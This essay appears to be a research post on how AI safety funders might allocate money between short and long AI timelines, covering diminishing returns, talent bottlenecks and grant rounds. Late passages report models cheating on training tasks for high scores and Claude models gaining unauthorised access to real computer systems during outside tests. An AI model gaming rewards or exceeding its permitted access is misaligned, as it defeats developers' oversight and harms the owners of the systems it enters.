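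Dickens reached a much higher figure in a later model with a different purpose. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) asks how one donor should spread a fixed fund if money stops mattering once AI transforms the world. The donor would like to give equal amounts each year until then. If the date were equally likely to be five or ten years away, the donor would give 15% of the fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a median of seven years, the donor would give about 20% of starting wealth a year at first, then less. The model doesn't include a diminishing-returns curve or investment growth, so the rise from 5% to 20% doesn't show that the field can absorb more money.

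Other donors' future giving can matter as much as any of these inputs. In *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens, 2020), giving later looks better if the movement doesn't grow and nobody else spends money on the problem, while growth and outside spending favour giving now. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* applies similar reasoning to today's large donors. The philosopher Will MacAskill had suggested in a draft that such a donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, thinks 30 to 50% would be better, partly because it expects philanthropic funding to grow faster than investments in AI, so that a dollar saved for 2030 would join a much larger pool.

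Cook and Corlouer consider the poor treatment of outside research their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. Cotton-Barratt's result depends on the amount of outside research.

### Steps that cannot overlap

Cook and Corlouer's equation for research includes an exponent, α, that describes how existing research affects the cost of new research. It is positive if earlier work splits problems into pieces that more people can tackle at once, and negative if progress increasingly depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve. They set α to zero because they didn't know which tendency was stronger, and gave a plausible range of −1.5 to 1. Changing α to either 0.5 or −0.5 raised the best spending rate, and they could not explain why highly serial research (negative α) should call for faster spending.

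A negative α makes research more expensive, but it doesn't give research a minimum duration. The funder can still buy any amount in a month by paying enough. A true serial dependency is stricter. Suppose that a project has steps that must happen in order and take s months in total, plus w person-months of work that people can share freely. With n people, the project takes:

T(n) = s + w/n

A hypothetical project has 12 months of steps that must be done in order and 60 person-months of work that can be divided among people. Five people finish in 24 months, ten in 18 and thirty in 14. Doubling the team from five to ten saves six months, but doubling it from thirty to sixty saves only one. If the deadline is 12 months away, no team can finish in time, however large. If it is ten years away, one person can meet it alone by finishing in six years.

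With a deadline of D months, the project needs w/(D − s) people, and this number rises without limit as D approaches s. The returns to hiring therefore depend on how much time remains beyond the ordered steps. Gan's 17.2-month minimum in the previous section is a limit of the same kind. Cook and Corlouer's model comes closest to such a limit in an optional "fire alarm" period of about six months, when the funder knows that AGI is imminent. They expected that only a few researchers inside the leading company would have the access needed to do useful work, so they set the research exponent to 0.05, which means that doubling the money produces only 3.5% more research. The exponent is also an assumption, and their main results leave out the fire alarm period.

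### A field with too few supervisors

None of the spending models accounts for the time it takes to train people. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, each of whom can supervise three juniors, and becoming a senior takes at least two years. If AI arrives in two years, the field can supervise only 300 juniors before then, so the 301st adds nothing, like the thirty-first stipend in the earlier training programme.

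If AI is ten years away, juniors can become seniors and take on juniors of their own. The field starts with room for 300 juniors. After ten years, it will have about 619 seniors and room for 1,858 juniors if it grows 20% a year, or about 259 seniors and room for 778 juniors if it grows 10% a year. Funders can therefore eventually support hundreds more juniors than the field could take at the start.

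But each additional junior is worth less as the field grows. If returns are logarithmic in the size of the field, the marginal value of a junior falls to a little under two fifths of its level at 300 juniors when there are 778, and to about a sixth when there are 1,858. It falls further if value depends on cumulative effort. Three hundred juniors do 600 person-years of work in two years, while a field that starts at 300 and grows 20% a year does about 7,800 in ten years. One more person-year is worth about a thirteenth as much after 7,800 as after 600.

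This field can use only 300 juniors before a near deadline, but it will have done far more work by a distant one, so both sides of the dispute are right about it. A funder who expects AI in two years should fill all 300 places, because each junior is worth a lot, and then stop hiring juniors.

Adding a senior has a different effect. With a two-year deadline, one more senior makes room for three more juniors, an increase of 1%. With a ten-year deadline and 20% compound annual growth, that senior leads to about six seniors, who make room for roughly 19 more juniors, also an increase of 1%. If returns to size are logarithmic, the two increases are worth the same, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth model. But if the extra senior never trains a successor, they make room for only three juniors out of 1,858 by the ten-year deadline, or 0.16%. Whether field-building keeps its value over a long timeline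 therefore depends on whether new seniors train more seniors.

Training delays also reduce what juniors can contribute. If a recruit needs 18 months of training before doing useful work, a two-year deadline leaves six useful months, or 25% of the time the funder pays for. A ten-year deadline leaves eight and a half years, or 85%. Money for the near deadline is then about 29% as effective at producing work as money for the far one. Under Cotton-Barratt's median estimates, which concerned much longer periods, near-deadline funding is the better choice only above 30%, so it falls just short. With 12 months of training, the figure is 56% and near-deadline funding remains the better choice.

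Hiring seniors from other fields would weaken the argument for saturation most. If 20 experienced machine-learning researchers moved into safety and could direct juniors after six months, the field would have room for 360 juniors with 18 months left. Some juniors might also work well alone, or each senior might direct four juniors instead of three, which would make room for 400. People who began training years ago may also be about to qualify. If they bring the number of seniors to 144 by the end of the second year, the field will have room for 432 juniors, but extra money today will not have produced the new seniors.

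The ten-year figures are just as sensitive to assumptions. Growth may stop after five years because the easiest recruits have all joined, as Ord expected of movements in general. The field would then have about 249 seniors and room for 746 juniors, so a funder would have fewer people to support, but each would be worth more. Seniors may also leave for AI companies, or spend so much time supervising that their own research suffers.

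## What strategists and funders estimate

The training example depends on figures nobody has measured, such as how many new researchers go on to supervise others. Strategists usually skip the equations and estimate leverage directly. For example, in Forethought's note on short timelines, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor set aside how likely each date is and estimate how much good the safety community could do if it knew the date.

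MacAskill and Taylor describe three worlds. If companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, progress afterwards will probably be very fast, because better software alone can drive it. Few governments or industries other than software will have adopted AI by then, and no binding international agreement will exist. The safety community will be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money in time. If automation comes by 2035, AI at today's level will have had almost a decade to spread through the economy, and a different company, a government project or China may be in the lead. They expect progress after automation to be slower in that world, and slower again if automation comes by 2045. They think China and the United States are about equally likely to lead in the 2045 world.

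MacAskill and Taylor's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers can start on the problems of 2027 now, so they think such people should probably focus on short timelines. Funders have to wait for projects to start and for new researchers to learn the work, so MacAskill and Taylor advise them to focus on 2035. They think 2035 has more room for money, even though more people will have worked on the problem by then and they expect fewer great opportunities. They expect fewer because the risk will probably be lower and because governments and philanthropists will have had longer to notice it.

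Their doubts about spending on short timelines concern tens of billions of dollars, far more than most donors have. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recently approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Twenty billion dollars would pay for 125 grants of that size. Even if MacAskill and Taylor are right that nobody can spend such a sum well by the end of 2027, a donor with $50 million might still find excellent uses for that money. They base their doubts on how little time there is rather than on what past grants achieved.

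Coefficient Giving's staff describe a more mundane limit, a shortage of grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they estimate that a new AI grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, they say, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The post was written to recruit grantmakers, so the funder had a reason to make the job sound valuable. If its staff are right, there is useful work to fund now, and the funder could support more of it within months by hiring. But the post also mentions many critical gaps for which the funder has received no good applications. To fill them, its staff look for someone able to found a new organisation and help that person start it, which takes far more staff time per dollar. A shortage of founders is harder to fix than a shortage of grantmakers,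 and it is closer to what MacAskill and Taylor have in mind.

### Why success in 2035 might be worth more

MacAskill and Taylor count two ways of doing good. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The other is to improve the future that follows if no takeover happens. Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover, and K the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale where 0 is the value of a future after a takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future. If b marks the situation without some piece of work and x the situation with it, the work's value is:

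(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the value of reducing takeover risk. It depends on K_b, so preventing a takeover is worth more in a world that would otherwise go well. The second term is the value of improving the future, and it depends on Pₓ because a better future has value only if people survive.

To estimate K_b, they assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one and that reaching such a future requires four things to go right. Each percentage below assumes that no takeover happens and that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

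| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76 / 80 / 75% | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97 / 96 / 95% | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57 / 65 / 55% | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50 / 55 / 40% | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1% |
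| Value of the future, as printed | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the future is worth 30 to 50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one (Taylor's figures give 29% and MacAskill's 54%). Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 one to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced people could plausibly manage this, but doubt that funders could.

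The two sets of figures give similar ratios but very different values. Taylor values the future in 2027 almost five times as highly as MacAskill does, mainly because she is far more optimistic about whether people with good values will have power. Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the bottom two conditions, which account for a factor of about 1.25 in Taylor's estimate and 1.47 in MacAskill's. These two are also the hardest to estimate. Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about the last one. Taylor's percentages for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14 as she calculated, and correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%.

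One reader of the note questioned its assumption that the United States will lose its lead if AI takes longer. MacAskill and Taylor assume this because China may learn to make advanced chips and may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over other countries on the 2027 timeline, 30% on the 2035 one and 50% on the 2045 one. If China gains that advantage, she thinks there is about a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power. If China's chance instead stayed at 10% and the United States gained the difference, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration would, by her other figures, be about 88% in 2035 and 90% in 2045, rather than 80% and 75%. So a reader who rejects the assumption about China should value the later dates more than Taylor does.

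None of this measures diminishing returns, because K_b multiplies every reduction in takeover risk by the same amount, no matter how much has already been spent. Suppose the first $100 million spent on either date reduces the risk by 0.4 points and the second by 0.2. If success is worth 40% more in 2035, so are both reductions, but the second is still worth half as much as the first.

The estimate affects when a funder should switch from work aimed at 2027 to work aimed at 2035. Suppose the two dates are equally likely, a dollar aimed at 2027 currently reduces risk three times as much as one aimed at 2035, and returns are logarithmic. By MacAskill's figures, total work for 2027 could roughly double before 2035 became the better choice. By Taylor's, it could grow to about 2.3 times its current level. But MacAskill and Taylor say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another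 day, could easily have made the future look most valuable on short timelines. They consider the numbers less important than the general lesson that the value of success can differ between dates.

They tentatively recommend a focus on dates like 2045 for people trying to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided, because people are more likely to avoid a takeover if AI takes longer. They don't know whether improving the future will be easier by then. The community will understand the problem better but will probably have less influence over leading AI projects, especially if governments run them.

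### Ord's slow projects and Greenblatt's reply

Ord thinks people working on AI are probably underrating projects that need five or more years to produce results. Over the next three years, such projects would usually achieve less than quicker ones, but some eventually achieve far more than their founders could have alone. In 2009 he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", Ord did not know what Dafoe meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might arrive too soon for it to matter.

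These examples show what patience can achieve, but all three are successes, and nobody has counted the fields and organisations that people tried to start at the same time and that failed. They also give little evidence of marginal value, which a funder would need to know when deciding whether to support more slow projects. For example, the first book for a general audience on a neglected risk can reach people who have never heard of it, but the tenth has to find readers the other nine missed.

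Ord thinks AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of a project finishing too late. He does not claim that slow projects are always better. He isn't sure how much work the community already aims at each date, though he sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines. One commenter on his essay thought people were neglecting short timelines, because researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never ask how anyone would solve them if AI arrived soon.

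Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of the essay, including the need for a wide range of dates, but still thought most of the field's talent should focus on short timelines. One reason was that he expected AI research to be automated fairly early. He also thought short timelines offered more leverage, partly because they are neglected and partly because people can aim their work better when less has changed. He expected people to think more practically about a problem that is close. He also thought that short timelines were riskier and that most safety work could therefore achieve more in them.

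Even if short timelines are more dangerous, whether to focus on them depends on how high the overall risk is. *What timelines to act on*, by Delaney, includes a version of the argument from risk on each side of its list. If the overall risk is low, much of it probably comes from AI arriving unusually soon, so help is most needed on short timelines. If the risk is very high, humanity may survive only if AI takes a long time, and work for later dates may do more good. Both cases can arise if the chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve like Cook and Corlouer's. If that chance is 50% on short timelines and 90% on long ones, a small improvement in preparation raises it about 2.8 times as much on short timelines. If the chances are 5% and 50%, the same improvement does about 5.3 times as much on long timelines.

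Greenblatt sympathized most with an objection close to MacAskill and Taylor's position. It holds that much of the community's work should aim to improve the future, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He didn't accept either claim then, but said he was very uncertain. But he largely agrees with MacAskill and Taylor about people who can start direct work today.

### Where the threefold weight comes from

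Multiplier's calculation about the master's degree quantifies an argument like Greenblatt's. Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving devised the calculation in *Timelines to what?*, using four periods, each about as long as a presidential term except the last. He multiplies each period's share of important AI decisions by a weight for leverage, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%.

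| Period | Share of importance | Weight | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The weights alone move the years before 2029 from the least important period to the most important. Levin adapted them from an internal survey that Coefficient Giving conducted in 2024, using the median answers to what he calls "a slightly different question". He describes the adaptation as crude, and does not publish the question, the number of respondents or how far their answers differed. A median of 3 could come from 50 people who all answered between 2 and 4, or from five people whose answers ranged from 0.5 to 30, and the first would be much more reliable.

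Without weights, the degree gains the student 18 points and loses 15, so skipping it is better if work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as work from 2029 to 2036. Levin gives the earlier work a weight of 3, and even half that would favor skipping the degree. The weight for the years after 2036 makes no difference, because he assumes that the degree's benefits end by then.

The size of the weight matters more to a funder, and it will change as people act on it. One of Levin's two reasons for the high weight before 2029 is that the period is neglected, which becomes less true as more people work on it. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changes, tripling the total work the period will receive would reduce its weight from 3 to 1 and its share after weighting from 44% to about 20%. The survey might have shown how quickly the weight falls if it had asked for the weight at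 two levels of spending, but Levin reports only one.

He isn't sure that the field's present allocation is far from the one his numbers imply, and he does not use the result to argue that the field should move towards short timelines. Ord suspects that it has already gone too far in that direction. Delaney suggests finding out how the community divides its effort between timelines, which would help settle this disagreement without requiring agreement on when AI will arrive.

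### Which work can wait

Delaney gives four reasons to focus on shorter timelines and five to focus on longer ones. The reasons for longer timelines include that many people in the field are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years, and that the Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to listen to advocates of AI safety. Delaney thinks the reasons for shorter timelines are slightly stronger and suggests acting as though AI will arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks it has a 30% chance of arriving. That date is roughly early 2029 on the forecast Levin attributes to Greenblatt and closer to 2033 on Ord's broader forecast, so people following the same rule could choose quite different projects.

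One of Delaney's reasons for favouring shorter timelines is option value, the benefit of being able to change plans later. Someone who prepares for AI in 2028 can still prepare for 2035 if it doesn't arrive, but someone who spends 2027 preparing for 2035 can't go back and prepare for 2028 if it does. A reader of the post thought this was the most important consideration. In the reader's view, delaying work for long timelines does little harm, so people should work for short timelines now and for long timelines later, if there is still time.

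The argument works well for a research project that takes a year. If nobody needs the result before 2035, starting in 2031 loses nothing, and by then people may have a better idea of which question to ask. It works less well for work that has to grow gradually or be done in sequence. Delaney himself notes that people can't rush community-building at the end. Negotiating an international agreement may be another example, since it takes governments many successive steps.

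A simple example shows the effect of delaying a grant. Suppose a funder can make one grant now and another in three years, and thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will arrive in between. One grant will pay for direct research and the other for field-building, which grows by 20% a year but is useless if AI arrives within three years. If AI arrives later, the research will be equally useful whichever grant came first, but field-building will be worth about 1.7 times as much if it starts now rather than three years later.

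If field-building grows 20% a year and the chance of an early arrival is 25%, research should come first when having it in time for an early arrival is worth more than about 2.2 times what the late-starting field-building would be worth on a longer timeline. With 10% growth, the threshold falls to about 1. With no growth, delaying field-building would lose nothing, so research should always come first. The option-value argument is therefore strong for work whose benefits don't compound, but much weaker when they do. It also weakens if an early arrival is less likely. At a 10% chance, the threshold with 20% growth rises to about 6.6.

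The example assumes that research done for an early date keeps all its value if AI arrives later. Greenblatt makes a weaker claim, that work aimed at short timelines usually transfers "pretty well" and rarely does much harm if AI takes longer, whereas work aimed at long timelines seems less useful if AI arrives soon. This makes sense for experiments that teach researchers general skills. A method for monitoring today's models may also help researchers start developing methods for later ones. A plan to train students over six years, however, achieves little by 2028.

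Ord gives reasons to expect less transfer. By 2035, the leading companies, the core technology of AI and the people in government may all be different, so work tailored to present conditions could lose much of its value. If advocates win attention by warning of AI in 2028 and nothing transformative happens, officials may dismiss their later warnings. A reader of Greenblatt's reply pointed out that AI companies use the possibility of short timelines to justify building more powerful systems, which would be a serious harm on any timeline. Greenblatt acknowledges that people aiming at short timelines should think about harm on longer ones, but does not think such harm is usually a major problem.

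How steeply returns to short-timeline work fall depends partly on how much of that work remains useful on longer timelines. Suppose the thirtieth monitoring project adds little before 2028 but trains four people who are still in the field in 2035. A funder who considers only 2028 would conclude too early that monitoring work is saturated. The funder would be right if those four people left, or if their skills applied only to models no longer in use. Nobody in this exchange gives figures for how often either happens.

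### A small group of people

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* is more recent than Coefficient Giving's 2024 survey. It covers attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders of work on existential risk, 59 of whom answered in February 2026 and let the organisers publish their answers. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033, where AGI means AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs, better and more cheaply than people. Several respondents said that including manual jobs made their dates later.

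The organisers also asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into each kind of risk, on a scale from −2 to +2. Preventing takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight leaning towards fewer resources. This result came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more resources. Work on AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and work on improving the future scored +0.51. Respondents could also name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15% named technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

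This pattern fits MacAskill and Taylor's view that preventing takeover matters relatively more on shorter timelines and improving the future relatively more on longer ones. It could also mean that respondents think technical research already has plenty of money compared with the alternatives, and so is further along the curve of diminishing returns. A score of −0.14 doesn't measure how quickly marginal value has been falling. One commenter thought some respondents had read the question as asking which areas should grow, and others as asking how to divide a fixed budget. Two people who agreed about marginal value could therefore give different answers if one wanted every area to grow and the other wanted to move money between areas.

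The summit's participants also wrote memos, and the organisers report broad agreement that talent, not funding, currently limits AI safety. This supports the talent-bottleneck argument, but it is the organisers' reading of the memos, not a survey result. The same commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they held similar views, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on AI risk. An organiser accepted that the event drew heavily on one circle but thought the commenter overstated how much the recommended reading had influenced the answers.

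The strategists in this debate are at least as closely connected. Levin takes his forecast, his importance shares and most of his arguments about leverage from Greenblatt. Delaney and Cotton-Barratt commented on drafts of MacAskill and Taylor's note, and Delaney then cited it in his own post. People who know a subject well often know one another, and these strategists still disagree about a lot. But when several of them say that talent limits short-timeline work, a funder should count fewer independent opinions than there are people saying it.

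A better survey could measure how quickly returns diminish. A reader of Delaney's post suggested a table with a row for each kind of work, a column for each timeline, and a rough estimate of leverage in every cell. Respondents could fill in each cell twice, once for the next $100 million at present spending and once for another $100 million after spending had doubled. If someone thought the first sum would reduce the risk by 0.3 percentage points and the second by 0.15, their answers would fit logarithmic returns, while a second figure of 0.03 would imply that the field was close to saturation.

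## How much extra short-timeline work the field has absorbed

Without such a survey, the closest evidence is what happened when one funder doubled its spending. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

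If only people already in the field could do useful work within two or three years, a funder growing as quickly as Coefficient Giving should soon have run short of work worth funding. In March 2026, Alexander Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some staff would be busy creating organisations able to use large sums in 2027 and 2028. By May, his colleagues expected to direct about $1 billion, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

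But money committed now may pay for work done after a short-timeline deadline. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. If it spends the money evenly, someone who expects automated AI research by the end of 2027 should count less than half of it. The totals also include field-building, and Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even on long timelines. $1 billion is also far below the tens of billions that MacAskill and Taylor doubt anyone could use in time.

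### Two open calls for research

Open calls test the claim about existing experts more directly, because anyone can apply. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving concluded that more capable AI had made safety experiments easier, and that the field now lacked money and people more than research ideas. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications in 21 areas of technical safety research, including from people who had "barely thought about them". Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million. The funder planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough.

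Its technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger says the call helped, but the $157 million covers everything the team funded that year, so the call didn't necessarily spend four times its budget. The team also started from a low base. Berger describes its start as slow. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reports that about $25 million of its 2024 spending went to one kind of project, tests of what AI agents can do.

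Applicants first sent a 300-word summary, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. It aimed to decide about two months after receiving a full proposal, and then had to complete legal checks before payment. If the funder met these targets, a researcher who applied promptly could have had money within about four months.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and funds safety research, ran a slower and more selective round. Its Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. New partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had meanwhile brought the budget to £27 million, so this funder also raised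 its budget rather than underspending.

Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* (2025). Ministers announced the awards on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the call opened, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Payment normally comes later. For someone who believed in July 2025 that AI research would be automated in two years, more than a quarter of the remaining time had passed before the researchers knew they had a grant.

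Some of the winners were new to AI safety. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour, and they will apply that work to controlling AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method whose results may be easier to predict. Researchers this experienced don't need the training that a new graduate does. But a project funded in February 2026 has less than two years to produce something useful by the end of 2027, and newcomers will spend part of that time learning which alignment problems matter. The round shows that money can quickly attract experienced researchers to the field, but it is too early to say how much they will contribute.

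### Why so many applicants were rejected

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded about 7.5% of its applications. Another of the Institute's programmes, described in its *Strengthening AI resilience*, made 20 awards of up to £200,000 from over 300 applications, a rate of just under 7%. Rates this low might mean that good projects are scarce, but they might equally mean that assessors lacked the time to recognise good projects, or that the money ran out.

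If 200 of the Alignment Project's 800 applications deserved funding but assessors had time to examine only 100 of them properly, the published figures would look much the same as if only 60 deserved it. The timetable left one week between the deadline and the first-stage results. Unless many people applied early, the assessors had to read more than a hundred summaries a day. The Institute says it judged every one on relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the strength of the team. Assessors can rule out proposals unrelated to alignment from a quick reading, but they are probably worse at judging an economist's unfamiliar idea that way.

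The budget also affected how many projects were funded. According to the AI Security Institute, the first round awarded over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project. (Ministers announced only that £27 million was available through the fund.) At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and funding the whole shortlist would have cost about £45 million. The extra £12 million therefore paid for roughly 27 more projects that assessors considered good enough. That is some evidence against saturation at this scale, but nobody yet knows whether the last 27 were nearly as good as the first 33. The Institute could find out by comparing their results in a few years. It could also ask a second panel to score a random sample of the rejected applications. If the panel wanted to fund many of them, then the round was limited by money or assessors' time rather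 than by a lack of good projects.

The evidence for a shortage of assessors is clearer at Coefficient Giving, which had the money. It closed its call for AI governance proposals without setting a date for another. Its staff say they needed the time to look for founders of new organisations, though they would have preferred to do both. They also say they routinely hire fewer grantmakers than planned.

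Some readers of Coefficient Giving's recruitment post weren't persuaded. One named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use immediately, and asked why that needed more grantmakers. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people temporarily to assess grants, and that they move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation might still lack money for several reasons. It might be seeking other donors to reduce its dependence on one, or waiting for staff to review its grant. It might also be able to use more money productively, but not well enough to meet the funder's standard.

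The last reason concerns diminishing returns, while the one about waiting concerns staff time. An outsider can't tell which limit matters more without knowing how often each reason applies. According to the reply, most of the new staff time would probably go into identifying gaps and recruiting founders. Temporary assessors can help review existing proposals, but they are less useful when the proposals haven't been written yet. Decisions also still take time with temporary assessors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rounds as closing between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November.

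Another reader estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 worked full-time as grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, and thought one grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number was how many people *could* work on safety if funded. That is right in principle, but this number is much harder to estimate, and a funder who believes potential projects are plentiful will always seem to need more grantmakers.

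### How quickly organisations have grown or moved staff

Epoch's $68 million grant is a rough test of whether new money adds capacity or only raises pay. The grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch over the previous four years, and Coefficient Giving's yearly support will rise by a factor of at least 2.7. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, which suggests that each unit of capacity costs about the same as before. This comparison leaves out Epoch's other income, and the expansion is still under way. Redwood Research is also expanding, with more than $70 million over two years.

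Funders have grown as well. Coefficient Giving went from just over 100 staff to nearly 150 during 2024, across all the causes it supports, and planned to hire about 70 more in 2026.

A company can reassign staff faster than any of these organisations can hire them. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, because its new model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and its older monitoring methods were no longer adequate for its own use of AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had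 returned by early summer.

These engineers already worked for the company, had managers, and were used to building its products. Their tasks were also fairly well defined, such as blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to the files that contain Anthropic's models. An engineer can do such work without studying how an AI system might deceive its developers. So the claim that only existing safety experts can help in time looks wrong for security. But the 150 engineers did not become alignment researchers, and a donor couldn't have bought their time on the same terms.

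Other work at Anthropic was harder to speed up. The company trains its models on large numbers of practice tasks, and a model can earn high scores on some of them by cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each flagged task, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them. Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April the company stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and it temporarily removed over 10% of them to fix them. More reviewers might have helped, but only if they could tell real problems from false alarms.

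An organisation can find useful work for 150 extra people and still leave an important weakness unaddressed. Anthropic acknowledges that the security effort also had a gap in its coverage of evaluations, especially those run by outside groups. One of those groups ran the tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which the company disclosed in July.

### Which limits money can ease within two years

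Computing power is usually the easiest input to buy. In its 2025 funding call, Coefficient Giving offered money for cloud computing and access to commercial models, and expected to decide some of those requests faster than others. A researcher whose experiment is ready can start using the credits within days. But training a model as large as those of the leading companies would cost more than most safety budgets and require engineers who know how to do it.

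Grant assessment can also speed up within months, partly because a funder can change its own rules. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute. New staff can also help fairly soon. Some of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers joined straight from university and directed large sums within 18 months. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a platform meant to give more newcomers a chance to prove themselves. Faster decisions may be worse, however. One commenter on the recruitment post had the impression that funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

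Managers take longer to find. Coefficient Giving says it can hire only so many junior people before it needs experienced ones to supervise them, and this is probably true of the research groups it funds. Money can pay for a search outside the field, and Coefficient Giving says much of its success in starting new organisations has come from people outside its immediate networks. Someone who has run a large team elsewhere doesn't need to learn management, but still has to recruit staff and make plans. This is why Coefficient Giving thinks money received now is worth more than money received in two years. A manager hired in early 2027 might have a team working well by the end of that year, but one hired in the middle of 2028 would be of little use to a project due that December.

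Senior research judgement, the ability to tell which experiments are worth doing and whether their results mean anything, responds least to money over two years. Higher pay can bring a senior researcher to an organisation within months, but whether that adds anything to the field depends on where the person worked before. Ten people who move to nonprofits from safety teams at AI companies don't add to the field's numbers, though they may be freer to choose their work, whereas it gains ten if they come from teams that make AI more capable. Berger writes that some of the people his organisation tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company, and that it won't match those salaries. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was already a well-known alignment researcher, so its $160 million grant adds judgement to the field only if it lets him direct more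 people than before, or if he attracts experienced people who wouldn't otherwise have worked on safety.

Access to frontier models, the most capable ones, depends on the companies that own them. Anyone can experiment on a released model, but some work needs a model before its release or with its safeguards reduced. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR among the outside groups that have tested its models. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It has since resumed them, but asks testers to use sealed computing environments, check those environments before every evaluation and monitor the models continuously. A grant could pay for these precautions within a few months, but it could not oblige a company to give a new group access or to keep that access open.

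Security clearance, which people need for work involving classified information, is the input that philanthropic money affects least. In the United States, a government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor each applicant, and the investigation often takes months, so it would help anyone who will need clearance in 2028 to find a sponsor in 2027. A donor can help a policy group hire people who already have clearance, but this usually takes them away from other work.

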